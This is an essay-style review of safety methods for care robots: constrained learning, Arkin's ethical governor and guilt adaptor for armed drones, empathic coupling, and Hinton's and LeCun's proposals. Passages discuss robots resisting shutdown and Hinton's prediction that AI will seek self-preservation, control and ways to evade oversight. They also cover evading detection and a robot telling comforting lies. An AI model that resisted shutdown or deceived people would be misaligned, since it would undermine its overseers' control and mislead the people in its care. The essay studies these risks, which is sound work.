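A limit on expected cost applies only to the average, but when people are around, the worst trip matters most. With a limit of 2.3 violations per trip, a robot could make ninety-nine faultless trips and commit 200 violations on the hundredth. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of such behaviour, and their robot's worst trips were far milder than those of the reward-only robot, but the limit doesn't rule it out.

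Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the average with a question about the robot's present situation, namely whether there is still some way to continue without a violation. They write this as

V(s) = max over behaviours of (min over time of ℓ)

where ℓ is the safety margin at each moment, positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. (They also discount later moments slightly.) For each way of continuing, the formula takes the worst moment, and then it picks the continuation whose worst moment is least bad. If V is negative, a violation is coming whatever the robot does. During training, the robot learns from task reward alone while its estimate of this safety value is high enough, and learns only to get back to safety when it isn't.

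Tayal and Nambi counted a trip as successful only if the robot reached its goal without a single violation. SafeVLA's method succeeded by that standard in 59% of navigation trips and 34% of fetching trips, while theirs succeeded in 68% and 49%. Roughly half the fetching trips with their method therefore still involved a failure or a violation. They report that safety costs fell by 57% on average across five environments, though the five reductions in their results average about 48%. All the trips were simulated.

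Another response is to leave the learned behaviour alone and restrict the robot as it acts. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective, and adds a layer of explicit constraints that works without further training. The simplest such constraint is a cap on speed or force, which holds however badly someone has taught the robot. A cap also limits the harm a robot can do while it is still learning. A toddler who hits people is too weak to do much damage, but a robot starts out as strong as an adult or stronger unless its makers limit it.

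### Harmful lessons and unfamiliar rooms

Pitti concedes that a robot that learns by testing hypotheses must be allowed to fail. The usual solution is to let it fail in simulation, but Zhang and colleagues found that those failures need to be realistic. A robot they trained in simple single rooms without the special hazards was less careful when finding an object, incurring 5.0 penalty points instead of 1.9, and it succeeded only 64.5% of the time.

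After simulation, teachers can supervise the robot through stages, such as carrying cold water past a dummy before hot soup past a person, and raise the limit on its force only when it does well. These stages also help catch bad teaching, because someone can check what the robot has learned against what it was supposed to learn before giving it more freedom. But the checks catch only habits that show up in the tests, and a robot that has picked up its owner's impatience might show it only in a crowded corridor.

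Lessons can also fail in new surroundings. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, changing only the colours in the scene raised the cost on the fetching task from 9.0 to 15.3. In 81 kinds of scene unlike those in training, including hospitals and shops, the robot's average cost stayed low at 1.0, but it completed only 39% of its tasks. The researchers also scored it on five hazards that a language model had proposed after training, and its cost was 0.53, against 11.14 for the reward-only robot. This is weak evidence that the robot had learned to recognise danger in general, because the original five types already covered at least 95% of the violations that the new ones flagged.

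There is less evidence from physical robots. Zhang and colleagues ran their model on a real two-armed robot for one pick-up task and describe its obstacle avoidance as consistent with the simulation. This is encouraging for picking things up from a table, but it does not show whether a robot could learn to handle a frail person this way.

### Learning about falls without letting anyone fall

Learning by trial and error from real falls would be intolerable. Suppose the care robot with the soup tries each of its three options in 20 falls, which would take 60 years in all if the owner fell once a year. On average, standing still would lead to 6 fractures, catching the owner to 1, and putting the soup down first to 5. The trials would cause 12 fractures, 4 scalds and 10 damaged robots, and the robot still couldn't tell whether putting the soup down first is better than doing nothing.

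In simulation, the robot can practise thousands of falls in an afternoon. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a model that generates video of what each action would lead to, and trains a VLA on the safety costs predicted from that video. It deals with handling objects, so someone would still have to supply realistic data on how people fall. If the simulated people fell too stiffly, the robot would learn to catch them rather than real people. Teachers could next use weighted dummies, and then volunteers in a harness with a bowl of lukewarm water.

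A robot can also learn from near misses. Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model grade each moment of a trip for danger, and compared these grades with a signal that changed only on collision. The graded signal led to higher success rates in three of four environments, but also to more violations in two of them. A care robot could similarly learn from the times its owner stumbles and recovers.

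Even with good simulated falls, a limit on average harm may teach the wrong thing, because falls are rare. If one trip in 1,000 includes a fall, standing still causes an average of 0.003 points of harm per trip (3.0 ÷ 1,000). A limit of 0.01 would allow the robot to watch every fall. Designers would have to set a separate limit for trips with a fall, and even this gives odd results if the robot also earns a reward for keeping the soup in the bowl:

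| Limit on average harm to the owner in a fall | What the robot learns |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | Always put the soup down first (harm 2.5) |
| 2.0 | Put the soup down first in 69% of falls, otherwise catch |
| 1.0 | Put the soup down first in 6% of falls, otherwise catch |
| 0.6 | Always catch (harm 0.9), because no option meets the limit |

The mixtures arise because a robot can meet a limit on an average by choosing at random. In the last row, the limit is impossible to meet, so the penalty for harm keeps rising until the soup no longer affects the robot's choice, which produces the best behaviour. Tayal and Nambi's method produces this behaviour more directly. Once the owner starts to fall, every option carries a risk of injury, so the method drops the reward for saving the soup and the robot looks for the least harmful action.

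That works only if the safety margin measures harm to the owner. The standard scoring sheet in *ShieldVLA* is for avoiding obstacles, and 14 of its 19 points concern being near, moving towards or touching one. A robot that learned to treat its owner as an obstacle would back away when its owner fell.

The robot can learn some of this lesson without any falls, real or simulated. A carer can tell it, through the kind of channel that Turing wanted for orders, that it may drop the soup to catch someone. Keeping the robot from unlearning this may be harder. An owner who sends the robot away several times a day teaches it to keep its distance, and years may pass without a fall in which coming closer would have been right. A robot that keeps learning at home would therefore need regular practice at catching people, or a catching response that everyday corrections cannot change.

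## Affective design: guilt, vulnerability and shared distress

Affective design could keep a care robot from losing its readiness to catch its owner as it learns. Experience would still shape the robot's habits, but its designers would fix the internal states that those habits serve. If the owner's distress always worsens the robot's state, the robot will still have a reason to help after routine corrections. However, one of the most detailed designs of this kind is for robots that carry missiles.

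### Guilt that takes weapons away

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his group designed software for military robots that decide when to fire. He hypothesized that such robots could eventually act more humanely than human soldiers. An "ethical governor" checks each lethal action before the robot carries it out. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan require the governor to warn the operator of any possible violation and to let the robot look for another plan.

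The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is close to a hospital". It then checks the attack against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any attack that violates one. Even if an attack violates none, the governor allows it only if a rule requires it. Finally, the governor searches for a combination of weapon, aiming pattern and release position that is likely to hit the target and does little other damage. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner tested this in a simulation where a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it is allowed to attack. The drone's controller orders it to fire, as it does by default at any identified enemy. The governor classifies the cemetery as a protected cultural landmark, stops the attack and reports the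 reason.

The governor's strict prohibitions depend on correct information. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will be able to tell combatants from civilians accurately, which they say was not yet possible in most situations. The governor can also permit an attack because it underestimates the damage. For such cases, *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) adds a component that uses a variable called guilt to change the robot's behaviour after it has done harm.

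After each attack, the robot compares the damage it observes, or hears about from people on the ground, with the damage it predicted. If the result is significantly worse, guilt rises. Criticism from operators can raise it too. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

increase in guilt = a × (sum of each kind of harm × its weight)

The factor a is 1 for missions of low military importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. In a simulated mission of medium importance, an unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrols between two areas. It bombs its first target after estimating that there will be no civilian casualties or excessive damage, but two civilians die and the blast badly damages a nearby building.

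| Harm | Amount | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Damage to buildings beyond what the target justified | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The amounts in the last two rows measure how far the robot underestimated the damage. The contributions add up to 77, and multiplying by 0.75 gives 57.75 points of guilt. This exceeds the threshold for the most destructive class of weapon, so the helicopter can no longer use its bombs. It attacks the second target with missiles and again kills more civilians than it predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor switches off every weapon until an operator overrides it or people review the mission. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission, so the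 robot cannot regain the use of its weapons by behaving well.

Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily and present the mission only as a proof of concept. It shows that the software works as designed, but not that it would save lives. The results also depend heavily on the weights. A civilian death that the robot predicted, and that the target was important enough to justify, adds 0.75 points, so guilt would pass its maximum only after 134 such deaths. With these weights, guilt reflects the robot's prediction errors much more than the harm it does. If the mission had been of high importance, the first attack would have added only 38.5 points.

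Arkin and colleagues state that the robot does not feel guilt. They use the word because people feel guilt about a particular act and change their conduct as a result. But people who feel guilty often try to work out what went wrong, whereas the adaptor only withdraws weapons. Arkin and colleagues planned a review that could turn the causes of a mistake into new prohibitions, but had not implemented it.

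Arkin and Ulam believe that the method would also work in eldercare. A care robot that unexpectedly scalded someone could lose permission to carry hot liquids, which would make its owner's next fall less dangerous. But if it bruised its owner while catching them and lost permission to touch people quickly, it would let the owner fall the next time. Taking abilities away makes a robot safer only where doing less is safer, which is usually true of weapons but often not of care.

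In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to add other emotions, including compassion and remorse, to robots used in elder and child care. He warns that artificial emotions deliberately encourage people to become attached to a machine, and the EPSRC group had the same worry about companion robots. The guilt adaptor at least avoids this problem, because it works just as well if the robot never displays its guilt.

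### Machines with something to lose

Arkin's helicopter can lose its bombs without becoming worse off by any measure in its own calculations. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who study the neuroscience of feeling, want machines to have something at stake. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they observe that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own overriding goal.

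Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, keeping variables such as temperature and energy within the range they need. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mind's way of registering the body's condition, and think that a machine with a similar process might gain a source of motivation and a way to evaluate its actions. They propose building such machines from soft materials. Engineers have already made soft electronic skin that detects damage in several places at once. A robot with this skin could detect a cut or a burn as it happened, while a rigid arm might detect nothing until a part stopped working.

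Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, apply the idea to empathy in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argue that work on artificial empathy concentrates on recognising emotions and displaying suitable responses, and neglects being affected by those emotions. They say this promotes sociopathic behaviour, which only vulnerable, fully empathic AI can prevent. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable explains that human sociopaths can also learn to respond to other people's emotions purely intellectually, but that this hardly stops them from doing harm. Sociopaths at least fear the consequences for themselves, whereas AI has no pain or fear of death to restrain it. Damasio's remedy is a machine that acts "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". This resembles the maternal instincts that the computer scientist Geoffrey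 Hinton wants AI to have.

The comparison with sociopaths leaves out why they are dangerous. They want things for themselves, such as money or power, and other people's pain doesn't count against getting them. A robot that reads faces without being affected need not want anything for itself. The Andersons' medication robot has nothing at stake when a patient refuses a pill, but it considers the harm to the patient because its principle includes a duty to prevent harm. An unaffected robot is dangerous when nothing else in its objective accounts for other people. Giving such a robot a goal of self-preservation would make it more dangerous, because that goal could conflict with their welfare. The argument therefore supports making robots vulnerable only if they also have empathy, the combination Christov-Moore and colleagues call for.

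The proposal also lacks detail where it most needs it, on how to decide which actions should count as harmful. In Crable's account, designers would give an AI internal variables that stand for its health. Harmful actions would upset the balance of these variables, and good ones would restore it. Damasio has a US patent on the idea. If designers list the harmful actions, they are back to writing rules. The alternative is to connect the robot's variables directly to the condition of another person or machine.

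### Rewarding the return to balance

Homeostasis becomes something a machine can learn from once designers turn it into a reward. A function D, called the drive, measures how far the machine's internal state is from its set point, the value that the state should have. The reward at each step is the reduction in that distance:

reward = β × (D before − D after)

Here β is a constant that scales the reward. In one simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), the set point for energy is 0, D is the square of the energy level, and β is 100. Each step uses 0.003 units of energy, and a meal adds 0.1. An agent at −0.5 that eats moves to −0.403, so D falls from 0.25 to about 0.162 and the reward is about 8.8. At −0.1, the same meal gives a reward of only 1.0. At the set point, the reward for eating is about −0.9, because the agent then has too much energy.

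The formula thus makes food more valuable to a hungry agent and discourages overeating, without a rule about either. An agent also gains nothing overall by starving itself and then eating, because it loses as much while its energy falls as it gains while its energy recovers. Yoshida and Man also want the agent to be vulnerable in the stricter sense that a bad internal state makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. In another of their simulations, an agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can no longer move to fetch food.

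### When agents help each other

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) asked what would make such an agent help another. They based their first test on an experiment with capuchin monkeys, which may share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. In the simulated version, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. At each step, the first agent either eats or passes food to its partner. The trial ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, or after 2,000 steps otherwise.

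Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent, with 20 runs of each. Where they coupled the agents, they added half the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

| Version | Observes the partner's energy | Coupled to the partner | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | no | no | Hardly ever passes food |
| "Cognitive empathy" | yes | no | Hardly ever passes food |
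| "Affective empathy" | no | yes | Passes food often, needed or not |
| "Full empathy" | yes | yes | Passes food mostly when the partner is low |

Only the coupled agents kept both themselves and their partners alive for long. Suppose the agent is high and its partner is low. If the agent passes food, its partner recovers, but the agent has a 10% chance of becoming low because it didn't eat. Over one step, passing food is worthwhile if the partner's state counts for more than a tenth as much as the agent's own. It counts for half as much in the coupled versions and for nothing in the others, even if the agent can observe its partner.

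The agents that only observed their partners got no reward for keeping them fed, so their failure to help follows almost by definition. The later experiments are more informative. In a corridor with five positions, the partner is trapped at one end and the food is at the other, so the agent has to learn to fetch the food, carry it and hand it over. Again, only the coupled agents learned to help.

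In the third environment, both agents move freely in a two-dimensional field. Yoshida and Man gave each agent a 0.05% chance per step of an accident that leaves it unable to move. Without help, it dies about 300 steps later. Coupled agents fetched food for an immobile partner. Agents without coupling did not learn to help, even though they might have had a selfish reason to, since they could need rescuing themselves. This suggests that a robot designer shouldn't expect self-interest alone to produce helpfulness, at least in agents this simple.

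Yoshida and Man's experiments do not show that the helper has to be vulnerable, because they did not include an agent with no needs of its own, whose only drive was its partner's. Such an agent would presumably have passed food to its partner at least as readily as a vulnerable one. Mathematically, the coupling is a weight on another agent's welfare, much like the weights a designer gives to fractures and scalds.

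### Reading another's state from the outside

In these first experiments, the agent received its partner's exact energy level, which no robot could know about a person. Yoshida and Man (2025) therefore had each agent display an "emotional expression" of five numbers, which a fixed neural network generated from its energy level. The agent could observe its own expressions and its own energy, so it trained a second network, a decoder, to infer energy from expressions. It then applied the decoder to its partner's expressions.

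The table gives the average number of steps that both agents in the corridor survived. Some observing agents received the partner's raw expression, and others received the decoded energy level.

| Version | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes only, expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observes only, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
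| Both, expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Both, decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that started at the set point and never ate would last about 333 steps (1 ÷ 0.003), so the agents that only observed did almost nothing for their partners. Training the decoder more than doubled survival in the agents with both kinds of empathy. For agents that were only coupled, the difference is too small relative to the margins to be certain. Yoshida and Man did not expect untrained decoders to help and could not fully explain why they did. Even a random decoder may make the agent's state depend on its partner's, so that feeding the partner sometimes happens to benefit the agent.

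The method assumes that both agents have the same body. The same network generated both agents' expressions, so whatever an agent learned about its own expressions was also true of its partner's. Members of one species may resemble each other closely enough for this to work. But teaching a care robot to grimace when its battery is low wouldn't help it understand a person with a broken hip. It would have to learn what human expressions mean from examples or teachers, as any emotion-recognition program does, and then link its own state to what it recognizes. Asada's proposal that a robot first experience artificial pain has the same problem, unless that pain resembles a person's in both its causes and its effects.

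### Trading places

Bussmann and colleagues found a way to make an agent considerate without giving it homeostatic needs or access to another's feelings. Their method, Empathic Deep Q-Learning, builds on a standard technique in which a neural network estimates the value of a situation, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect from there. The empathic version also constructs an imaginary situation in which the agent and somebody else have traded places. It estimates what that situation would be worth to the agent, and combines the two values:

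combined value = s × (own value) + (1 − s) × (value in the other's place)

The number s measures how selfish the agent is. When s is 1, the agent ignores everybody else, and when s is 0, it serves only what it believes are the other's interests.

In the first test, a robot shares a small grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a point for every step it remains in working order, up to 500. When they collide, their positions determine which of them gets hurt. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often, because this removed the only danger to themselves. Less selfish ones took longer to learn, but eventually survived without hurting the cat. They did this without being told that cats matter, because they had learned how much a collision harmed them and predicted the same harm to the cat.

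In the second test, a robot and a simulated human collect nine batteries. Each one's first battery is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. The batteries are worth 5.4 points in total if the robot takes all nine, but 7.4 if the two split them five and four. Rewards were most equal when s was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took less than the human, so a robot can be more unselfish than fairness requires.

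Each result is an average of only five runs, and the researchers programmed the exchange of places by hand. The exchange worked even when the robot couldn't see the cat. They also point out that some rewards shouldn't carry over, since a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket and a cat would not. The opposite mistake would be worse in a home, where a robot that is immune to hot soup might assume that its owner is too. Man and Damasio's soft bodies would help, because a machine that can be damaged by heat and impact has experiences that carry over better. As another remedy, Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other party signal when something has gone badly wrong for it.

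### How much the owner's fall has to matter

In the running case, suppose the care robot's internal state worsens by the expected damage to the robot plus k times the expected harm to its owner, where k is the strength of the coupling. With the same weights as before, its state worsens by 3k if it stands still (A), by 0.9k + 1 if it attempts the catch (B) and by 2.5k if it puts the soup down first (C). The 1 in B is the expected damage to the robot.

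| k | A: stand still | B: catch | C: soup down first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | A or C |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.25 | C |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | B |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 | B |

The catch beats C when 0.9k + 1 is less than 2.5k, so the robot catches its owner only if k exceeds 0.625. Yoshida and Man's coupling of 0.5 would be too weak. Their scale is unrelated to soup and fractures, so this doesn't count against their result. But it shows that a coupling strong enough for sharing food may be too weak for a rescue that puts the robot at risk.

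At a coupling of 1, the order to keep away counts as much as it did in the earlier weighing, and the robot makes the catch if the harm of disobeying is below 1.1. At a coupling of 2, this limit rises to 1.6.

Coupling gives the robot a reason to help, but it does not enable the robot to act in time. An owner who is starting to fall is not yet hurt and may look more surprised than in pain, so a robot that reacted to visible pain would start moving after the fracture. The robot has to predict the owner's future distress from the way they are moving, and to learn this it needs the same practice with simulated falls and weighted dummies as any other learning robot.

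### What vulnerability does to the robot's priorities

Asimov ranked a robot's self-protection below everything else, whereas Man and Damasio put it at the centre. The running case shows a possible drawback of their approach. If damage to the robot has a weight of v instead of 2, the catch requires a coupling of more than 0.3125 × v. Doubling the robot's vulnerability from 2 to 4 raises the necessary coupling from 0.625 to 1.25, while a robot that gave damage to itself no weight would make the catch at any positive coupling. The robot's concern for others therefore has to rise in proportion to its concern for itself, or it becomes a worse carer.

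Supporters can reply that designers control both numbers and can set k well above the threshold. They can add that a robot with some concern for its own condition will also look after its battery and joints, as its owner needs it to. This is a reasonable answer for damage, but a robot that preserves itself may also resist being switched off. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown for bad behaviour might only encourage it to evade detection.

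Whether a homeostatic robot resists being switched off depends on its internal state. Its reward is the reduction of its drive, so its future reward can never exceed β times its present drive. When every variable is at its set point, the drive is zero and the robot has nothing to gain from staying on. A robot with an empty battery, or a coupled robot whose owner is in pain, does have something to gain and might resist until the battery was charged or the pain had eased. This assumes that being off does not count as a bad state, but a designer who made self-preservation the overriding goal would probably count it as one. It is safer not to count being off as a bad state, and to connect the switch so that the robot's software cannot block it.

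### Faked and hidden distress

A robot that responds to signs of distress also responds to false ones. A bored child could fall over repeatedly to see it come running, and a thief could call for help to lure it out of a room. Suppose a faked fall hurts nobody if the robot stays back, but catching the person still risks scalding them and damaging the robot. With a coupling of 1, the robot does better to put the soup down first if it believes that more than 30% of apparent falls are faked. With a coupling of 2, the threshold is 55%. A strongly coupled robot is thus easier to exploit, while a weakly coupled one that people have often fooled may fail to catch someone who is really falling.

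The robot can reduce the problem by using evidence that is harder to fake, such as how fast a body is moving and whether its feet are still beneath it. Designers can also limit what distress can justify. A prohibition like the ones in Arkin's governor could stop the robot from hurting one person to relieve another, however loudly the second person cried. Such a limit matters because the coupling has no upper bound. At a coupling of 100, the robot would accept guaranteed damage to itself to spare its owner a fiftieth of a point of harm.

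Owners can also mislead the robot by hiding pain out of pride, and they then get less help than those who complain. A robot whose state depends on what it perceives can improve that state by looking away, or by telling its owner comforting lies, as Asimov's mind-reading robot did. Designers could discourage looking away by making the robot assume its owner's condition is worse the longer it goes without checking. Lies are harder to prevent because they do reduce distress for a while.

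### Whether such machines could suffer

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because conscious machines might suffer. Software is easy to copy, so one mistake could produce suffering in a very large number of machines. The moratorium would clearly cover Man and Damasio's work, since they want machines with equivalents to feeling and hope to use them to investigate consciousness.

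One reply to the worry that these machines could suffer is that existing systems are much too simple. Guilt in Arkin's helicopter is a running total, and distress in Yoshida and Man's agents is a distance from a set point, as in a thermostat. This reply is convincing for these programs, but it will become less so as designers add soft skin, memories of damage and models of the machine's own body. There is no agreed test for when designers should stop.

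The objection also creates a dilemma for supporters of feeling machines. If a robot can be considerate without feeling anything, it doesn't need to be able to suffer, and a machine that only calculates other people's distress won't necessarily behave like a sociopath. If it does need to feel, making robots safe for people means creating beings that can be hurt, and perhaps selling millions of them. The experiments so far support the first alternative, since adding a single term to a formula was enough to produce helping. They involved only food and a few simple movements, so richer situations may require more. But a designer who wants a robot to catch its owner has good reason to try the added term first, and there is no evidence yet that feeling would make the robot better at this.

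## Does the human example carry over to machines?

Supporters of raising robots and supporters of giving them feelings both rely on a comparison with people. Turing and Pitti start from how children learn, and Damasio from how living things feel. Written out as an argument, the comparison has four premises:

1. Most people rarely do others serious harm.
2. Upbringing and feeling are a large part of what restrains them.
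3. A machine can have an upbringing and feelings, or something that does the same work.
4. These would restrain a machine as they restrain a person.

If all four are true, a machine with the right upbringing and feelings would rarely do anyone serious harm.

### How rarely people harm each other

Swedish court records fit the claim that most people seldom do serious harm on purpose. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 %*, examined the records of 2,393,765 people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. By the end of 2004, 3.9% of them had at least one conviction for a violent crime, which included threats and arson but not sexual offences. The 1% with three or more convictions accounted for 63.2% of all violent crime convictions. These figures are only a rough guide, because many violent acts never reach a court and the true share of violent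 people must be higher.

A care robot, however, is more likely to hurt someone by mistake than deliberately. Kind, well-raised people still spill soup on each other or fail to catch someone who falls, and crime records don't include these accidents. Fear of prison, limited strength and the presence of witnesses also help keep people from deliberately harming others.

The concentration of violence in a few people raises a further problem, because people differ from each other and robots of one model may not. Suppose any robot a company trains has a 1% chance of turning out as dangerous as a persistent offender. If the company trains 100,000 robots separately, about 1,000 of them will be dangerous. If it trains one and copies it to make all 100,000, there is a 99% chance that none will be dangerous and a 1% chance that all will. The expected number is 1,000 in both cases, but societies have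 experience only with dangerous individuals scattered among harmless ones.

### Missing feeling and violence

Psychopathy is a disorder that combines antisocial behaviour with callousness and low empathy. People with the disorder respond less strongly to another person's fear, sadness or pain. According to *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy*, they commit a disproportionate share of violence, although not all of them are violent. *The Role of Psychopathy in Subtypes of Aggression and Gun Violence* ranks psychopathy among the strongest predictors of violent behaviour.

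Many people with psychopathy are good at working out what others intend. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* therefore attributes their lack of empathy to how they process emotion, not to an inability to take another person's perspective. This supports the claim by Christov-Moore and colleagues that a machine could recognise emotions perfectly and still be dangerous.

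The link with violence is partly built into the diagnosis. The standard checklist has one group of items for callous and manipulative traits and another for a socially deviant lifestyle, which includes criminal behaviour. If only the lifestyle items predicted violence, the link would show only that people who have broken the law tend to break it again. *Pharmacotherapy of Primary Impulsive Aggression in Violent Criminal Offenders* notes that studies disagree about which group predicts violence better, but that the callous traits strongly predict it on their own.

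Among people in general, the link between empathy and aggression is surprisingly weak. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014) combined studies of adults from the community, universities and prisons. The average correlation was about −0.11, so differences in empathy account for roughly 1% of the differences in aggression (0.11² ≈ 0.012). This may be because the measures of empathy are poor, or because nearly everyone has enough empathy to hold back from serious harm and only a severe lack of it matters. In that case, designers would gain far more by ensuring that a robot's empathy never failed altogether than by continually increasing it.

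The type of aggression matters too. *Distinct profiles of reactive and proactive aggression in adolescents* found that teenagers with less empathy showed more planned aggression, but found no significant link between empathy and aggression in response to provocation. This is encouraging for affective design, because a robot doesn't get angry, and a dangerous one would probably resemble someone who hurts people to get what they want. But *The Relation Between Empathy and Aggression* explains that empathy may restrain people partly by helping them understand each other's motives, so that they don't mistake harmless behaviour for an attack. A robot that never retaliates wouldn't benefit from this effect.

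### Whom empathy favours

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy is a poor moral guide because people feel it most for those who are close or similar to them. It can even make people more aggressive towards others. In an experiment that PsyPost describes, participants decided how much hot sauce to assign to a stranger's competitor. Empathy for the stranger led them to assign more, but only if they had read that the stranger was distressed.

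A robot could have the same bias. If it is coupled five times as strongly to its owner as to a visitor, and both fall, it will help the owner first unless it can prevent more than five times as much harm by helping the visitor. Designers can remove this bias by making the couplings equal, which parents can't do with a child. But a robot that has watched its owner every day for years will recognise the owner's distress sooner than a stranger's, and equal couplings won't correct for distress it fails to notice.

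### What a child brings to its upbringing

Scolding teaches a child something only if the child is bothered by it. *The empathic brain* traces the weak response to other people's feelings in antisocial personality disorder to faulty development of the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Ordinary upbringing may therefore rely on dispositions that most children have before their parents teach them anything, whereas a robot has only the dispositions its builders give it.

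It is hard to tell from crime statistics how much upbringing contributes to violence. Falk and colleagues found that 24.9% of people with at least 11 violent convictions had a parent with a violent conviction, compared with 3.4% of people with no violent convictions. Violent parents may teach violence, but they also pass on their genes and often raise their children in bad neighbourhoods. Even in the most violent group, about three quarters had no parent with a violent conviction.

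Geoffrey Hinton told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that his students arrive either with a strong commitment to being moral or without much of one (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). He thinks this commitment forms when people are quite young, but he doesn't know how to create it. An engineer who wants to reproduce the process in a robot has the same problem.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests learning from parents, grandparents and preschool teachers, since they already raise intelligent beings with goals of their own. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes that developers begin with as much control as parents have over a newborn and gradually reduce it as the AI matures. Parents can reduce control fairly safely because everyone knows roughly what a ten-year-old can handle, but nobody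 has comparable experience with a machine.

### Hinton's proposal: the machine as mother

Hinton expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, so he reverses the roles of parent and child. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that any smart AI agent would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he wants developers to give AI maternal instincts, because he knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". He thinks most AI mothers would keep these instincts because they wouldn't want people to die.

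He repeated the proposal at a conference in Toronto in 2026, saying that AI should care more about people than about itself and that developers should stop modelling it on an obedient assistant. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him calling this "the best I can do here, so far". When a Canadian senator asked whether such instincts were possible, he answered that nobody knew.

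A baby's crying makes its mother want to help, but she decides how, and she will take away a pair of scissors however much the baby protests, so it's a stretch to say that the baby controls her. A maternal robot would be useful when its owner falls, because it would give little weight to the order to keep away and would catch them. But it might also stop its owner from going out alone, which an adult could reasonably resent. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, notes that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

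Boran herself objects that the metaphor treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. She adds that critics regard maternal instinct as partly a myth, and Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, also asks whether it exists. Hinton could drop the word "maternal" and keep the proposal, since fathers and adoptive parents care for children too. He would still need to explain why an AI would care for everyone, when parents care mostly for their own children.

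### LeCun's proposal: hardwired objectives

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". He would hardwire the architecture so that an AI can act only to complete objectives people give it, within guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, the two essential guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. LeCun also wants many simple rules, such as not running people over. Another of his examples, quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, is that a robot shouldn't swing its arm when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife.

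LeCun compares these guardrails to the drives evolution hardwired into animals. He notes that parental instincts also lead people to protect helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. This shows that care can extend beyond its original object, though not very dependably.

To respect a guardrail, a robot has to predict the consequences of its movements. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models" to make such predictions and has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). Winfield's consequence engine made similar predictions in an arena with a hole.

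Hinton and LeCun agree on empathy but disagree on whether a much smarter AI would submit to people. Hinton expects it to find ways around any attempt to subdue it, as eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* reports. In a post quoted by Futurism, LeCun points out that political, business and military leaders often direct people who are smarter than themselves. That is a good counterexample to Hinton's claim that mothers and babies are the only model of such control. But a general's advisers are only somewhat smarter than the general, and they depend on the job for their income.

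To keep the machine caring, LeCun relies on an architecture that leaves it no alternative, whereas Hinton relies on the machine not wanting to change.

When the owner falls, LeCun's submission guardrail favours standing still, while his empathy guardrail favours the catch. A low-level rule against spilling hot liquid near people would forbid the catch, although that rule, like the one about the knife, is sensible on almost every other day. The robot would then have to choose between standing still, with a harm of 3.0, and putting the soup down first, with a harm of 2.5 plus the penalty for disobeying. It would go to help only if that penalty was below 0.5.

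### A network that learns to care

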